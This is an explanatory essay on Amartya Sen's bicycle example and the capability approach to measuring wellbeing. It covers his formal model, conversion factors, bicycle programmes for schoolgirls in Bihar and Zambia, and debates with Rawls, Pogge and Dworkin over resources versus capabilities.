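# Sen's Bicycle: Commodities, Capabilities and the Measurement of Wellbeing

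## The bicycle example and the question it answers

Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about what to compare when judging whether one person is better off than another. Amartya Sen, the Indian economist and philosopher who won the 1998 Nobel Prize in economics, used the example of a bicycle to set out the options. A person may own a bicycle, and the bicycle can carry a rider. The owner may or may not be able to ride it, and riding it may or may not bring any pleasure. Anyone who wants to measure wellbeing has to decide which of these facts to count. Sen chose what the person is able to do, and the capability approach grew out of that choice.

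Welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges how well people fare under different arrangements, has mostly given two other answers, goods and utility. Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, explain that economists tend to identify a person's wellbeing with command over goods and services, and so look at income, which determines how much the person can consume. Often they then treat income as one of the things that determine the person's utility, and judge a society by adding up its members' utilities. Utility can mean happiness, pleasure or the satisfaction of desires, and some economists simply infer it from what people choose. Goods are a reasonable measure in that nobody can live without them and income is fairly easy to count. Utility has the advantage of describing people themselves rather than what they hold.

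### The example as Sen told it in 1982

Sen gave the fifteenth Geary Lecture in 1982 for the Economic and Social Research Institute in Dublin, which printed it the following year. He was discussing how to define poverty in rich countries, and used the bicycle to explain his idea of a standard of living. The example fills barely two paragraphs. *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (Sen, 1983) introduces it with "Take a bicycle. It is, of course, a commodity." Of the bicycle's several characteristics, Sen picks transportation. Having the bicycle lets a person move about in a way that he might not manage without it. That ability may in turn give him utility, "if he seeks such movement or finds it pleasurable". Sen then puts these in a sequence, from commodity to characteristic to "capability to function" to utility.

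A commodity is a good that a person owns or can obtain. Basu and López-Calva point out that we can say a man owns a bicycle without knowing anything else about him, but we may need to know a good deal about him to say what he can do with it.

A characteristic is a property of a good. Bicycles, mopeds and buses, for example, all provide transport, in different amounts. Characteristics are therefore more general than particular goods, but they still describe the goods and not their owner. Sen wrote in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) that the "quantification of characteristics does not vary with the personal features" of whoever possesses the goods (quoted in Clark, 2005, *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*). A bicycle has the same property of providing transport whether or not its owner can walk.

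A capability is a person's real ability to achieve something, whether or not he chooses to, whereas a characteristic is a property of a good. Sen uses himself as an example to separate the two. He may not be able to use the bike if he happens to be "handicapped". The commodity and its transport characteristic would still be there, but he could not get about on the bike.

Utility comes last, and is also a fact about the person, but a narrower one. Sen grants that utility reflects the use of the bicycle, but he objects that it measures the mental reaction to that use rather than the use itself. A cheerful person who cannot move around at all may therefore still score well.

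In the 1982 sequence, the ability to move is followed directly by enjoyment of the movement, with no separate stage for the moving itself. Sen calls this missing stage a functioning, meaning something a person actually does or is. By 1985 it had taken the middle place in the sequence. On page 10 of *Commodities and Capabilities*, as Clark reports, Sen distinguishes the act of bicycling from the happiness it generates. Whether the middle stage is the ability or the act hardly matters for somebody who cycles whenever she can, but it matters a good deal for an owner who can ride and prefers to walk, since she has the capability without the functioning. Basu and López-Calva make the same distinction with a man who stayed in Poland and did not go to Florida. To judge his quality of life, they argue, one needs to know whether he could have gone and decided against it, had no money for the trip,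 or failed to get a visa. In the formal version of Sen's model, a person's capability set contains all the combinations of functionings within reach, and the person lives out one of them.

Sen's 1982 claim for capability is fairly modest. "It can be argued", he writes, that of the four categories capability "comes closest to the notion of standard of living". Owning the bicycle may provide a basis for contributing to that standard, but he does not count ownership as part of it. He does not count the pleasure either, because he thinks a person can be happy without having a high standard of living.

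The bicycle example supports two claims, the first better than the second. The first is that commodity, characteristic, capability and utility are different things. The example shows this about as well as an example can, because it supplies cases in which a person has one without the next. The second is that capability is the right thing to measure, and here Sen relies on the ordinary meaning of "standard of living". Someone who wanted to know whose life feels better from the inside could accept that all four are different and still choose to measure utility.

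### What Sen took from Gorman and Lancaster

Sen took the notion of a characteristic from the economists W. M. Gorman and Kelvin Lancaster, whose papers Clark dates to 1956 and 1966. In their theory, a buyer wants a good for its properties, and different goods can supply the same property. Measuring characteristics is therefore an improvement on counting goods. For example, it would register that a family with no bicycle but a bus stop at the door still has transport, which a count of bicycles would miss.

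Measuring people by the characteristics they command is less crude than listing their goods, but it still misses the disabled owner's disadvantage. He commands exactly as much of the transport characteristic as any other owner of the same model, yet he cannot get to the shops on it. So when Sen lists what he considers the wrong focus for assessing living standards, he includes characteristics, "in the sense of Gorman and Lancaster", alongside commodities and utility. Without that step, an economist could reply to his argument against measuring by goods that he had merely described the goods badly.

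Sen's other stock example, bread, works the same way. In Clark's summary, bread has the characteristics of yielding nutrition and helping a social occasion along. The matching functionings are living without calorie deficiency and entertaining friends. Whether a loaf is enough for either depends on who eats it and in what company.

### Dating the example

Sen introduced the idea of capability before the bicycle example, in a lecture at Stanford on 22 May 1979 in which he asked what egalitarians should want to equalise. In that lecture, *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) proposes "basic capabilities", meaning being able to do certain basic things. He gives the ability to move about as an example, and adds meeting one's nutritional requirements, having the means to be clothed and sheltered, and taking part in the social life of the community. He also describes a disabled man with a jolly disposition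 whose heart leaps up whenever he sees a rainbow. Sen uses the rainbow again in 1982, with himself as the cheerful person who cannot move around.

Most of the later sequence is already in the 1979 text. Sen criticises the philosopher John Rawls for judging people's advantage by primary goods, a list of all-purpose means that includes liberties, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. He objects that Rawls looks at good things and not at what they do to human beings. Utility does concern this effect, he says, but measures it by people's mental reaction. That gives three of the four categories: goods, capabilities and utility. The 1982 telling adds characteristics and an everyday object to illustrate all four.

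A footnote in the Geary Lecture points to the book where the bicycle example next appeared. It refers to Sen's Hennipman Lectures, delivered in Amsterdam earlier in 1982 and due to be published by North-Holland as "The Standard of Living". They came out in 1985 as *Commodities and Capabilities*, volume 7 of the Professor Dr. P. Hennipman Lectures in Economics. *Sen on well-being* (2011), an Understanding Society blog post on the book's argument, describes it as a "very short book". The footnote can mislead readers because Sen used the abandoned title for a separate pair of lectures, *The Standard of Living* (Sen 1985), given at Clare Hall, Cambridge, in March 1985. The Amsterdam lectures came before the Irish one, so an Amsterdam audience may have heard the bicycle example first, but the Geary text shows that Sen was using it by 1982.

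### Crocker's reading

In *Functioning and Capability*, the philosopher David Crocker (1995) observes that a person may own a bike, be near it, and even be sitting on it while it moves, and still not be riding it. Riding is a functioning, a purposive activity that the person carries out by means of the bicycle. The bicycle is necessary for riding but not sufficient, and the riding is the rider's achievement. The word "having" can blur these distinctions. A household survey that asks whether the family has a bicycle will record ownership, but not whether anyone in the house can ride.

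He also thinks the example "somewhat misleading" if readers conclude from it that every functioning is a deliberate act, as cycling is. Sen extends the term to any "state of existence of a person", which includes many things that nobody does on purpose. Being physically fit is a functioning, whether or not cycling brought it about. Crocker finds food a better illustration and counts six functionings connected with it: choosing to eat, eating, enjoying the meal (or not), digesting it, being nourished, and working or playing as a result of that nourishment. Digesting, for instance, is not a deliberate act. This breadth matters for measurement because the functionings most important to very poor people, such as being free from malnutrition or avoidable disease, are largely states that are not deliberate acts, and somebody who relied only on the bicycle example might leave them out.

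The same breadth complicates the 1982 sequence. If any state of a person counts as a functioning, then so does the joy, boredom or fear that accompanies a ride, and Crocker confirms that Sen treats it as one. Pleasure then appears twice, as the final stage and as one of the things a person does or is. Martha Nussbaum, the philosopher who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, rejects this. She follows Aristotle in holding that pleasure attaches to an activity like the bloom on a healthy young person's cheek, and that nobody can coherently pursue it on its own. On Sen's usage, the contrast with utility differs slightly from the one in the 1982 sequence. Happiness is one functioning among many, and the mistake is to let it stand for all the others.

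### What later writers added

The 1982 passage describes only one owner, one bicycle, one characteristic and one obstacle, the owner's disability. Elsewhere in the lecture Sen says that movement may take more resources for people who are old or disabled, but he does not connect this to the bicycle. Much of what readers now associate with the example, including bad roads and laws about who may ride, comes from later tellings.

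Basu and López-Calva use two bicycle owners where Sen used one, which makes the example a direct comparison between people with equal goods. Sen's owner could not use the bike, but their disabled owner may be unable to go as far as the other, so the capability becomes a matter of degree. In their version, the bike can take its owner to work quickly or, "more importantly to most people", away from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* describes a child wobbling down the road, frightened at first and later excited, and counts the riding and both emotions as functionings.

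Clark went furthest, by asking why people ride. They cycle for exercise, to see their families, or to get to a job or the cinema, and they may value these things and see cycling only as a means to them. Cycling long distances can be tedious and painful and may damage health. Clark objects that Sen simply assumes the ride is good for the rider and yields utility. The point about utility is slightly unfair to Sen's 1982 wording, in which the ride gives pleasure only if the person wants to move or enjoys moving, but Sen never considers a ride that leaves the rider worse off.

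Clark could also draw on a 1998 survey that asked 157 people in two poor South African communities, a township outside Cape Town and an isolated rural village, about the good life. Nearly all of them said they would rather travel by car than by bike. Most ranked going further, faster and more efficiently as the main reason, many also mentioned happiness or fulfilling a desire, and several thought a car would bring them status and the respect of their peers. One teenager said that cars "look better". A bicycle and a car share the transport characteristic and both enable their owners to move about, so they are alike at the level of description Sen uses, even though the people surveyed saw a difference. More broadly, Clark objects that Sen bases his distinctions on the examples of the bicycle and bread, which together cover only three functionings, and that testing those distinctions requires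 a much more varied set of goods.

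## How abilities and circumstances turn a bicycle into mobility

The formal model that Sen published in 1985 applies to any goods and any functionings, so Clark's complaint about a narrow range of examples does not affect it. The model also shows the step at which a disability, a law or a bad road makes a difference. Basu and López-Calva use a subscript on each symbol to identify the person, but the versions below omit these subscripts.

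### Sen's model in symbols

The model starts from *x*, Sen's notation for the list of quantities of goods a person has, such as one bicycle and two loaves. A function *c* converts these goods into their characteristics, *c*(*x*), such as a bicycle's capacity to carry a rider and a load. This function is the same for every owner.

People then do something with their goods. Sen calls a way of using them a "utilization function", *f*, which converts characteristics into functionings. Riding flat out with an empty basket is one way of using a bicycle, and riding slowly with the shopping is another. A person chooses *f* for herself, but only from a set *F* of the ways open to her. What she achieves is then

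*b* = *f*(*c*(*x*)).

Here *b* is another list, with one entry for each functioning, such as how far she travels or how well nourished she is.

The disabled owner's disadvantage enters the model through *F*. Two people with the same *x* also have the same *c*(*x*), so if one can do more than the other with those goods, it must be because different ways of using them are open to each. Basu and López-Calva point out that, since *c* does not vary between people, one could drop it and let *f* act on the goods directly. This would not change the mathematics, but keeping *c* separate makes clear that a full description of the bicycle is not enough to determine what its owner can do with it.

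Suppose the goods stay fixed and *f* runs through everything in *F*. The result is the set of functionings possible with those goods:

*P*(*x*) = { *b* : *b* = *f*(*c*(*x*)) for some *f* in *F* }.

People can also sell, swap and buy. Sen therefore writes *X* for all the bundles of goods that a person can command, and calls these her entitlements. Letting both the goods and the way of using them vary gives the capability set:

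*Q* = { *b* : *b* = *f*(*c*(*x*)) for some *f* in *F* and some *x* in *X* }.

*P* describes what someone can do with the bicycle she already has, while *Q* describes what she can do given everything she could obtain, including a different bicycle.

### Four owners of the same bicycle

In this invented example, Asha, Ben, Chitra and Dev each own an identical £150 bicycle. Only two functionings count, the kilometres a person covers in an hour and the kilograms they carry. The pair (10, 20) means covering ten kilometres in an hour with a load of twenty kilograms.

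| Owner | What the owner can achieve | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Asha | (15, 0) or (10, 20) riding; (5, 10) on foot | Her strength and the weight of the load |
| Ben | (3, 5) by wheelchair | He cannot pedal |
| Chitra | (5, 10) on foot | A local ban on women cycling |
| Dev | (20, 0) or (12, 5) riding | A bad back, which rules out heavy loads |

If we also assume that anyone who can achieve a pair can achieve less, by going slower or carrying a lighter bag, then Chitra can do everything Ben can, and Asha can do everything Chitra can. The three have equal bicycles but unequal sets. Ben also has a wheelchair, so he owns more than Asha, yet his set is the smallest.

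Ben could achieve (12, 5) with a handcycle, which the rider propels with the arms and which costs £900 in this example. If he has the savings, the handcycle is among the bundles he can command, so (12, 5) is in his *Q* even before he buys it, although it is not in *P* for the goods he now owns. If he has no savings, selling the bicycle would raise at most a sixth of the price, so his *Q* stays as small as his *P*.

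Chitra can ride well, but she is banned from cycling. Another £900 would not lift the ban, and if she bought a better bicycle she would not be allowed to ride that either. She could spend the money on taxis, if there are any, but whether that would make up for the ban is part of the dispute over income as a measure of wellbeing.

Suppose that Asha prefers to walk. She leaves the bicycle at home and carries ten kilograms to market on foot, achieving (5, 10), the same as Chitra. A survey of the morning's journeys would record the same functionings for both women, even though only Asha could have ridden. In passages that Understanding Society quotes, Sen uses "well-being" for what a person achieves and "advantage" for the real opportunities she has, and he allows that someone may have the advantage and still "muff" it. Asha's choice is not a failure of this kind, because she likes walking, but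 the model would apply whatever her motive. Basu and López-Calva conclude that an assessment must include, for each person, at least the set she could choose from and the element of it that she achieved.

### When neither set contains the other

Comparing Asha with Chitra is easy because one set lies inside the other. Dev and Asha are harder to compare because neither set contains the other. Dev can cover twenty kilometres in an hour, which Asha cannot, but she can carry twenty kilograms, which he cannot. Measuring their speeds and loads more accurately would not settle who has the greater capability.

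Ranking Asha's and Dev's sets requires deciding how much a kilogram counts relative to a kilometre. Suppose each kilometre is worth one point and each kilogram *w* points, and each set is scored by its best combination. If *w* is a quarter, Asha scores 15 points and Dev 20. If *w* is one, Asha scores 30 and Dev still scores 20. Their scores are equal when *w* is a half. A courier of letters and a seller of vegetables could therefore rank the two differently even if they agreed on every figure in the table.

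In Sen's model, a person's functionings become a single number only through a "valuation function", which assigns a value to each combination. This function values each life a person might lead separately, so valuing the whole set of possible lives requires another rule. The simplest rule is to judge a set by its best member, but then Asha would lose nothing if every option except her best, (10, 20), disappeared. The rule is acceptable only if unused abilities have no value of their own.

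Carmen Herrero, an economist whose 1996 model Basu and López-Calva summarise, wanted to give priority to the person with the least capability, so she had to compare people's capability sets. She assumed an index that gives each person's set a number. One of her conditions is that a person's score must not fall if different goods would give that person a set containing the present one. None of her conditions determines whether Asha or Dev ranks higher, so choosing an index still requires a value judgement.

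Such cases are common even in a small example. Before Ben buys the handcycle, he can do nothing that Chitra cannot. Afterwards, he can travel more than twice as far as she can in an hour, but she can carry twice his load, so neither can be ranked above the other. With dozens of functionings, one set will seldom contain another. Sen's practical answer, which Basu and López-Calva quote from his 1992 book, is that a small number of "centrally important functionings" can take an assessment "a fairly long distance", especially when the subject is poverty in developing countries. Somebody still has to choose those functionings, and Basu and López-Calva admit that the choice could be criticized as idiosyncratic.

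### Conversion factors

The set *F* shows that Ben and Chitra have fewer options than Asha, but not why. In a 2005 survey of the capability approach, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns sorted the reasons into three groups and illustrated them with the bicycle. She kept both the groups and the example in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* (2017). She calls the reasons conversion factors because they affect how much functioning a person can get from a good.

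Personal conversion factors are characteristics of the individual. A bicycle gives little mobility to someone who is disabled, in poor physical condition or has never learned to cycle. Social conversion factors include laws, customs and relations of power. Robeyns gives the example of a rule that women may not cycle unless a male relative goes with them. Environmental conversion factors are physical surroundings, such as the presence or absence of paved roads or cycle paths. All three kinds can vary by degree. Someone who learned to ride as a child will get more mobility from a bicycle than a nervous beginner, and both will travel more slowly on a rough track.

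The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011, revised 2025) uses the same classification and explains why a capability requires more than a legal right. It describes a woman who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport. A second woman lives near a polling station, but her society does not let women vote. Neither has the real freedom to vote. Ben resembles the first woman, since nobody forbids him to cycle, and Chitra resembles the second.

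Sorting the factors helps in finding a remedy. Chitra needs the ban repealed rather than cycling lessons, and repeal would not help Ben. But the groups overlap more than the bicycle examples suggest. According to the encyclopedia, a wheelchair user can go only where there is wheelchair access, so kerbs and steps may limit Ben to three kilometres an hour as much as his legs do. A council could enlarge his capability set by lowering the kerbs, without changing his body or his possessions, but it might overlook this if his difficulty is classed as "personal".

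### Bicycles for schoolgirls in Bihar

Governments and charities have given out bicycles on a large scale, and economists have studied whether this keeps girls in school. The results show what people in different circumstances did with much the same good. However, the economists did not design their studies to test Sen's theory, and none of them measured anybody's capability set.

In 2006 the Indian state of Bihar began providing bicycles to girls who continued to secondary school. In *Cycling to School*, Muralidharan and Prakash (2017) used a large household survey to compare girls young enough to benefit with slightly older ones. Schooling might have been improving anyway, so they compared this difference with the same difference for boys, and then compared the result with that in the neighbouring state of Jharkhand, which had no such programme. By this estimate, the programme raised girls'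 age-appropriate enrolment in secondary school by 32% and cut the gap between girls and boys by 40%. The number of girls who sat the secondary school certificate examination rose by 18%, and the number who passed rose by 12%.

Most of the extra enrolment came from villages further from a secondary school. This is what one would expect if the bicycles worked by shortening the journey, since a girl who lives beside the school gains little from a faster way of reaching it. The average effect therefore leaves out large differences between girls who received the same thing.

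Jha, Jha and Islam (2025) studied twenty years of Bihar's tenth-grade examination results, together with surveys and interviews. They found that the bicycles and a separate cash scheme increased girls' attendance and their chances of a basic pass, but made little difference to top grades. Attending school and doing well there are different functionings, and doing well depends on much that a bicycle cannot provide.

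Social norms mattered more once the girls left school. For *Wheels of power*, Mitra and Moene (2017) surveyed 10,000 young people in Bihar and two neighbouring states. They found that girls who had received a bicycle were 22.9% more likely to complete school and 5% more likely to complete college. These girls were also more likely to report that they lacked permission to work outside the home. IGC's summary of the research, *Women's empowerment and changing social norms*, reports that many wanted jobs outside farming, but their families forbade it or they could find no work. Mitra and Moene suggest that the girls' aspirations had changed faster than the norms around them. Alternatively, more of these women may have noticed the restriction because more of them wanted to work.

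People who can ride may also stop cycling when their circumstances change. The BBC's *India's schoolgirls are leading a silent cycling revolution* reports that almost no girl in rural Bihar cycled to school in 2007 and that more than 13% did a decade later. Yet only 4.7% of working women cycled to work, compared with 21.7% of working men. Nibha, a woman in the article, still knew how to ride but gave up cycling when she married and moved in with her husband's family.

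### The Zambian trial

A randomised trial in Zambia gives firmer evidence of the bicycles' effects. Fiala, Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Wheels of Change*, worked with the charity World Bicycle Relief in 100 rural schools, randomly assigning 45 to receive bicycles and keeping 55 for comparison. The bicycles went to girls in grades 5 to 7 who lived more than three kilometres from school. The researchers drew a survey sample of 2,471 girls across all the schools. Nearly all of them walked to school, taking almost two hours each way on average.

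After a year the bicycles had cut the journey by 35 minutes each way, about a third. Girls arrived late 66% less often and missed about 29% fewer school days. The share who reported being teased or whistled at on the way fell by eight percentage points, from 37%. Mathematics scores rose slightly, but English scores did not.

The girls' general mobility, which the researchers measured with a separate index, did not improve. Surprised, the researchers asked parents and the local committees that supervised the bicycles why. The adults regarded a bicycle as a precious asset and let the girls use it only for travelling to school. The programme's contract also required the girls to use it primarily for this. In Sen's notation, the charity had added a bicycle to *x*, but the adults ruled out most of *F*. For any other journey, a girl was in much the same position as Chitra, who had a bicycle and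 could ride it but was not allowed to. This explanation comes from interviews, not from the random assignment, but it fits the rest of the results well.

The effect of distance was less simple than in Bihar. Fiala and colleagues divided the girls into three groups by how long their journey to school took before the trial, which depends on hills and poor paths as well as kilometres. The two groups with longer journeys saved more time than the group with the shortest, but absence fell most in the middle group, and the researchers detected no fall among the girls with the longest journeys. Either the ride was still too long for these girls or something else was keeping them at home.

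### Five years later

Garcia-Hernandez, Prakash and Steinert (2025), in *The Empowerment Paradox*, returned to 92 of the school areas in 2022 and interviewed 1,615 girls aged 15 to 19. Of those who had received a bicycle, 87% still used it. The restriction to school journeys seems to have loosened, since 48% used it for shopping, 40% for visits to a doctor or clinic and 31% for fetching water. More than half the girls said their fathers also rode it, and about a third said their mothers did. Sen's model gives each person a separate *x* and has no term for a bicycle that several people share, although the girl's capability set shrinks when her father takes it to market.

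The girls with bicycles reported more control over their lives and less violence at home. They had completed about as many grades as the comparison group, perhaps because Zambia had abolished fees for public secondary schools in January 2022. But 12% of the girls with bicycles had married before 18, against 4% of the comparison group, and 33% had been pregnant, against 22%.

Some of that gap may come from how the researchers recruited the girls. They could not trace the original sample, so they recruited a new one. In the bicycle areas they accepted only girls who had received a bicycle, while in the comparison areas they accepted any girl of the right age who had attended the school in 2017. The bicycle group was half a year older on average, and the regression they specify does not include age. At 16 or 17, half a year affects how likely a girl is to have married or become pregnant.

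Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues use Sen's ideas to interpret the marriages. Girls in the bicycle group reported better-off households and were more likely to have received a bride price, so the researchers suggest that some of them used their improved position to make a good match early. That could be right, but marriage at 17 is an achieved functioning, and the same marriage could be one girl's choice among several good options and another's only way out of her parents' house. To distinguish these cases, the researchers would have had to ask what else each girl could have done.

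## The argument against measuring by goods or income

Asha, Ben and Chitra own identical bicycles, so a measure that counts bicycles, or the money they would fetch, ranks the three as equals. Sen thinks that any resource measure can make this mistake. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Goods matter for what they enable people to do.
2. People differ in what the same goods enable them to do.
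3. These differences are large, and they are not all the person's own doing.
4. Equal holdings can therefore hide unequal advantage.

Almost nobody denies that people differ, but the case against measuring by income depends largely on how much they differ. If the differences were slight, income would be a good enough guide to what people can do, and it is far easier to collect. In his 1982 lecture, Sen gives the example of Kerala, which had the lowest average calorie intake of any Indian state but the highest life expectancy. He attributes this partly to medical services and the way people shared food, and partly to body size, since people in Kerala need fewer calories than the larger Punjabis.

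Disability usually makes a bigger difference than body size. A wheelchair user on an average income has to buy the wheelchair out of it and still cannot enter a building that has only steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a person "doubly worse off". Often the person's income is also below average, because the condition that limits what they can do with their money also makes it harder to earn.

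The clause about people's own doing is included because someone who never bothered to learn to ride has a weaker complaint than Ben. In *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that the clause settles nothing. Ben can say that his disability is not his fault, but Asha can answer that it is not hers either, and ask why she should have less money because of it. Pogge says each complaint already assumes an answer to what should be measured. He is right that blamelessness cannot show who should pay. But a measure of advantage needs only the fact that Ben can do less than Asha, whoever is to blame.

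### Whether some goods matter in themselves

A citizen who never intends to vote may still object to losing the right to vote, because the loss would mark her as inferior. The right seems to matter to her apart from anything she does with it. Sen could reply that she would lose her standing among her fellow citizens, which is a functioning in his broad sense of the term. That seems true, but if whatever makes a good valuable counts as a functioning, the first premise can hardly be false and is therefore not very informative.

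A different objection accepts that goods are only means but denies that much follows from this. *Capabilities versus Resources* (Kelleher 2013) discusses Sen's parable of three children who want the same flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob has no other toys, and Carla made it. Carla's claim does not depend on what she could do with the flute. Someone could agree that flutes are valuable only for the music people get out of them and still think Carla should keep hers. In a similar case from Pogge, two people do identical work for identical pay. Both want money only for what it buys, yet it may seem unfair to tax one of them less because he gets less out of his money.

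Sen accepts something close to this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* reports his example of life expectancy. Women tend to live longer than men, largely for biological reasons, so a government that cared only about an equal capability for long life would favour men in health care, which Sen thinks would be unfair. His measure is meant to show who is better off, which doesn't by itself settle who should get what.

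### Rawls and the normal range

Rawls's theory of justice secures equal basic liberties first. It then allows inequalities of income and position only if people have fair opportunities to reach the better positions and the inequalities benefit the least advantaged. Lowry (2018) explains that everything after the equal liberties is there to give them value. To identify the least advantaged, Rawls compares people's primary goods, assuming that everyone has capacities within a normal range. On this measure, Ben is no worse off than Asha if they have the same liberties, opportunities and incomes.

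Rawls made the assumption because he wanted to settle fair terms among people who can all cooperate over a full life before turning to harder cases. He left medical care to legislators, who would know how common an illness was and what treatment cost. He also thought that primary goods already take account of people's needs as citizens. Citizens need to be able to understand and act on principles of justice, and to form and pursue their own idea of a good life. Liberties, opportunities and income support both abilities, whatever a person's religion or ambitions.

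Sen replies that disability is not an abnormal case, since a large share of the poor in rich countries are old or disabled. If a theory leaves them until later, institutions based on it may exclude them permanently. Appealing to medical care does not remove the difficulty either, because treatment can return some people to the normal range but not Ben. Legislators deciding how much care a patient needs would also have to consider what the patient can do, which primary goods do not measure.

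Rawls objected in turn that measuring capabilities means taking sides about which lives are good. Pogge, who defends resource measures, thinks this is a bad argument because being well nourished and able to move about are useful in nearly any life, just as income is. Brooks (2021), in *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?*, is less sure that Sen can answer the objection. Sen presented capabilities as a revision of primary goods, and Brooks argues that Nussbaum's conception of capabilities can overcome Rawls's objections to that proposal.

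Pogge also offers an argument for Sen's position based on Rawls's own theory. Rawls asks which principles people would choose if they did not know who they would turn out to be. They want to succeed in whatever life they end up with, and they know that success depends on health and talent as well as income. They would therefore want extra resources to go to people with poor natural endowments, so that nobody had both poor endowments and few resources. Pogge finds the argument powerful against Rawls. He avoids its conclusion only by rejecting Rawls's thought experiment, partly because it takes account of what people receive but not of how institutions came to benefit or burden them.

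### Dworkin's insurance

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin avoided the difficulty by counting a person's physical abilities and health among his resources. Ben then has fewer resources than Asha, even though their bicycles are identical. Nobody can transfer the use of their legs to someone else, so Dworkin asks how much insurance people would have bought against disability before they knew whether they would need it. He argues that the state should base taxes and payments on that amount.

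If people would have bought £600 of cover against Ben's disability, he would get £600 and still be £300 short of the handcycle. Dworkin would say that Ben had his fair share, while Sen's measure would show that he still could not get about. Pogge considers the two views close, since both direct money towards people with weaker bodies and differ over how to set the amount. Sen's defenders can add that nobody could decide how much cover to buy without considering what life would be like without the use of their legs, so using the insurance to decide what society owes Ben relies on a judgement about his capabilities.

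The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, raises a different objection to Dworkin. He defines a division as equal when nobody envies anybody else's share, and she thinks this invites the suspicion that egalitarians are merely envious. In her theory, people are entitled to the capabilities they need to escape oppression and to take part as equal citizens. That would give Ben a claim to a wheelchair and to ramps at the town hall, but not obviously to a handcycle.

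### Pogge's defence of resources

Pogge does not count bodily powers as resources, but he thinks a well-designed resource measure can still handle most of Sen's cases. A job selling fast food in Alaska for $910 a month is worse than the same job in San Diego for $900, because heating and warm clothes cost more than the extra $10. A resource measure can subtract those costs. A pregnant woman needs more food to feed two people, and a resource theory can account for this without measuring anybody's capabilities. If a child loses the use of her legs in a traffic accident, society owes her compensation because it chose to have motor traffic.

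Pogge treats much of disability in the same way. Where traffic signals are visible but silent, the street suits sighted people better than blind people, and the state might make up for this by providing free guide dogs. If the signals also made a sound, justice might not require the dogs, even though blind people would still get around less well. Pogge thinks society owes everyone equal treatment, which need not produce equal capabilities.

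This theory is better than one that counts only income, but defending it means conceding much to Sen. A silent traffic light shows the same colours to everyone. We can find out that it favours the sighted only by asking who can use it to cross the road safely, which is a question about capability. Pogge allows that lists of capabilities can help in designing a resource measure. He also says that if people above the poverty line turned out to be malnourished, that would be a strong reason to revise the measure.

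The remaining dispute is about natural differences for which society bears no responsibility. Pogge thinks that applying a capability theory to these differences is insulting to the people it is meant to help. He argues that we can regard human variety as we regard eye colour, without ranking it. But to claim compensation for a poor natural endowment, a person must show that she is worse endowed than her neighbours overall, since they have weaknesses too. Pogge imagines officials writing to the "Naturally Disfavored" about their special benefits.

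Sen's defenders reply that a capability is not an endowment. Ben's capability set depends on kerbs and the price of handcycles as well as on his legs, so he can complain that he is unable to reach the shops without conceding that he is inferior. This answers most of the charge, but less of it where the only help available is money and claimants have to prove their incapacity to get it. Pogge's other complaint, that capability theorists rarely explain who should pay, is harder to dismiss. If people who need more food get it free, should those who need unusually little pay more tax? Kelleher agrees that a capability theory of justice has to show that the duties it creates are reasonable.

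Kelleher also points out that defenders of resource measures can agree with Sen that a disabled person is at a clear disadvantage, and deny only that justice requires society to remove it. Pogge thinks it would be intolerable for an affluent society to let poor people with congenital illnesses die untreated, but he would call helping them a duty of humanity rather than of justice. His defence of resource measures therefore concerns what people can demand as their due. It does not support using income to measure how well people's lives are going, and Sen's argument against that use succeeds.

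### Adjusting income for disability

In 1982 Sen suggested adjusting income rather than abandoning it. His "efficiency-adjusted level of income" would have units that reflect command over capabilities instead of goods. If Ben needs £150 a week to live as well as Asha lives on £100, his £150 should count as £100. Pogge makes a similar adjustment for the Alaskan's heating bill, but he allows for what anybody would need in Alaska, while Sen allows for what Ben needs.

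To estimate the adjustment, economists compare households with and without disabled members. They choose signs of a household's standard of living, such as whether it has savings, and examine how these vary with income and disability. In the simplest version,

*S* = *aY* − *dD* + other factors,

where *S* is the standard-of-living score, *Y* is income, and *D* is 1 if somebody in the household is disabled and 0 otherwise. The extra income that would cancel out the disability is *d*/*a*. If £100 a week goes with two more points and disability with one point fewer, the extra cost is £50 a week.

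Asghar Zaidi and Tania Burchardt used this method on British households in *Comparing Incomes When Needs Differ* (2005) and found that the extra costs of disability were substantial and rose with its severity. Wiebke Kuklys applied such an adjustment to British poverty figures in *Amartya Sen's Capability Approach* (2005). Before the adjustment, 17.9% of the whole population and 23.1% of people in families with a disabled member lived in families below the poverty line. The second figure rose to 47.4% when she allowed for the extra income those families needed. Lower incomes explain the initial gap of about five percentage points, but ordinary income statistics do not show the further 24 points.

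These estimates are probably too low, because the method detects what disabled people spend on their needs better than it detects the needs they leave unmet. Ben cannot afford a handcycle, so he does not buy one, and his money stays available for other things. His household may then score as well as Asha's for savings, and the method would show no extra cost.

More money cannot remove every disadvantage. Equipment cannot fully correct some impairments, such as blindness, and no addition to Chitra's income would lift the ban on women cycling. An average adjustment for each level of severity also hides differences between people, and it goes out of date when a city makes its buses accessible. Adjusted income is much better than unadjusted income for counting the poor, and it can be calculated from surveys that governments already run. But it works only where more money would give people the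 ability they lack.

### Poverty in a society of car owners

Disability and age vary within a society, but in the lecture Sen was mainly concerned with differences between societies. He used the bicycle to settle an argument about poverty in rich countries. Surveys of York, using a fixed standard based on nutrition and other basic requirements, had found 31% of the working-class population in poverty in 1936 and less than 3% in 1951. Politicians were ready to declare that poverty had been overcome. The sociologist Peter Townsend and others replied that necessities change as a society grows richer, so poverty is relative.

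Sen thought this correction was valuable but could go too far. If poverty only means having less than others, a famine that hits everyone need not increase it. Sen gives the Dutch "hunger winter" of 1944–45 as an example. He also argues that a man who can buy only one Cadillac a day is not poor just because his neighbours can buy two.

Sen argued that poverty is absolute in capabilities but often relative in goods. He took his main example from Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that the poorest respectable person in England would be ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes. The need for shoes is relative because it depends on other people wearing them. The capability is absolute in the sense that the wearer needs to avoid shame altogether, not just be less ashamed than his neighbours. In a richer country, the same capability requires more expensive goods.

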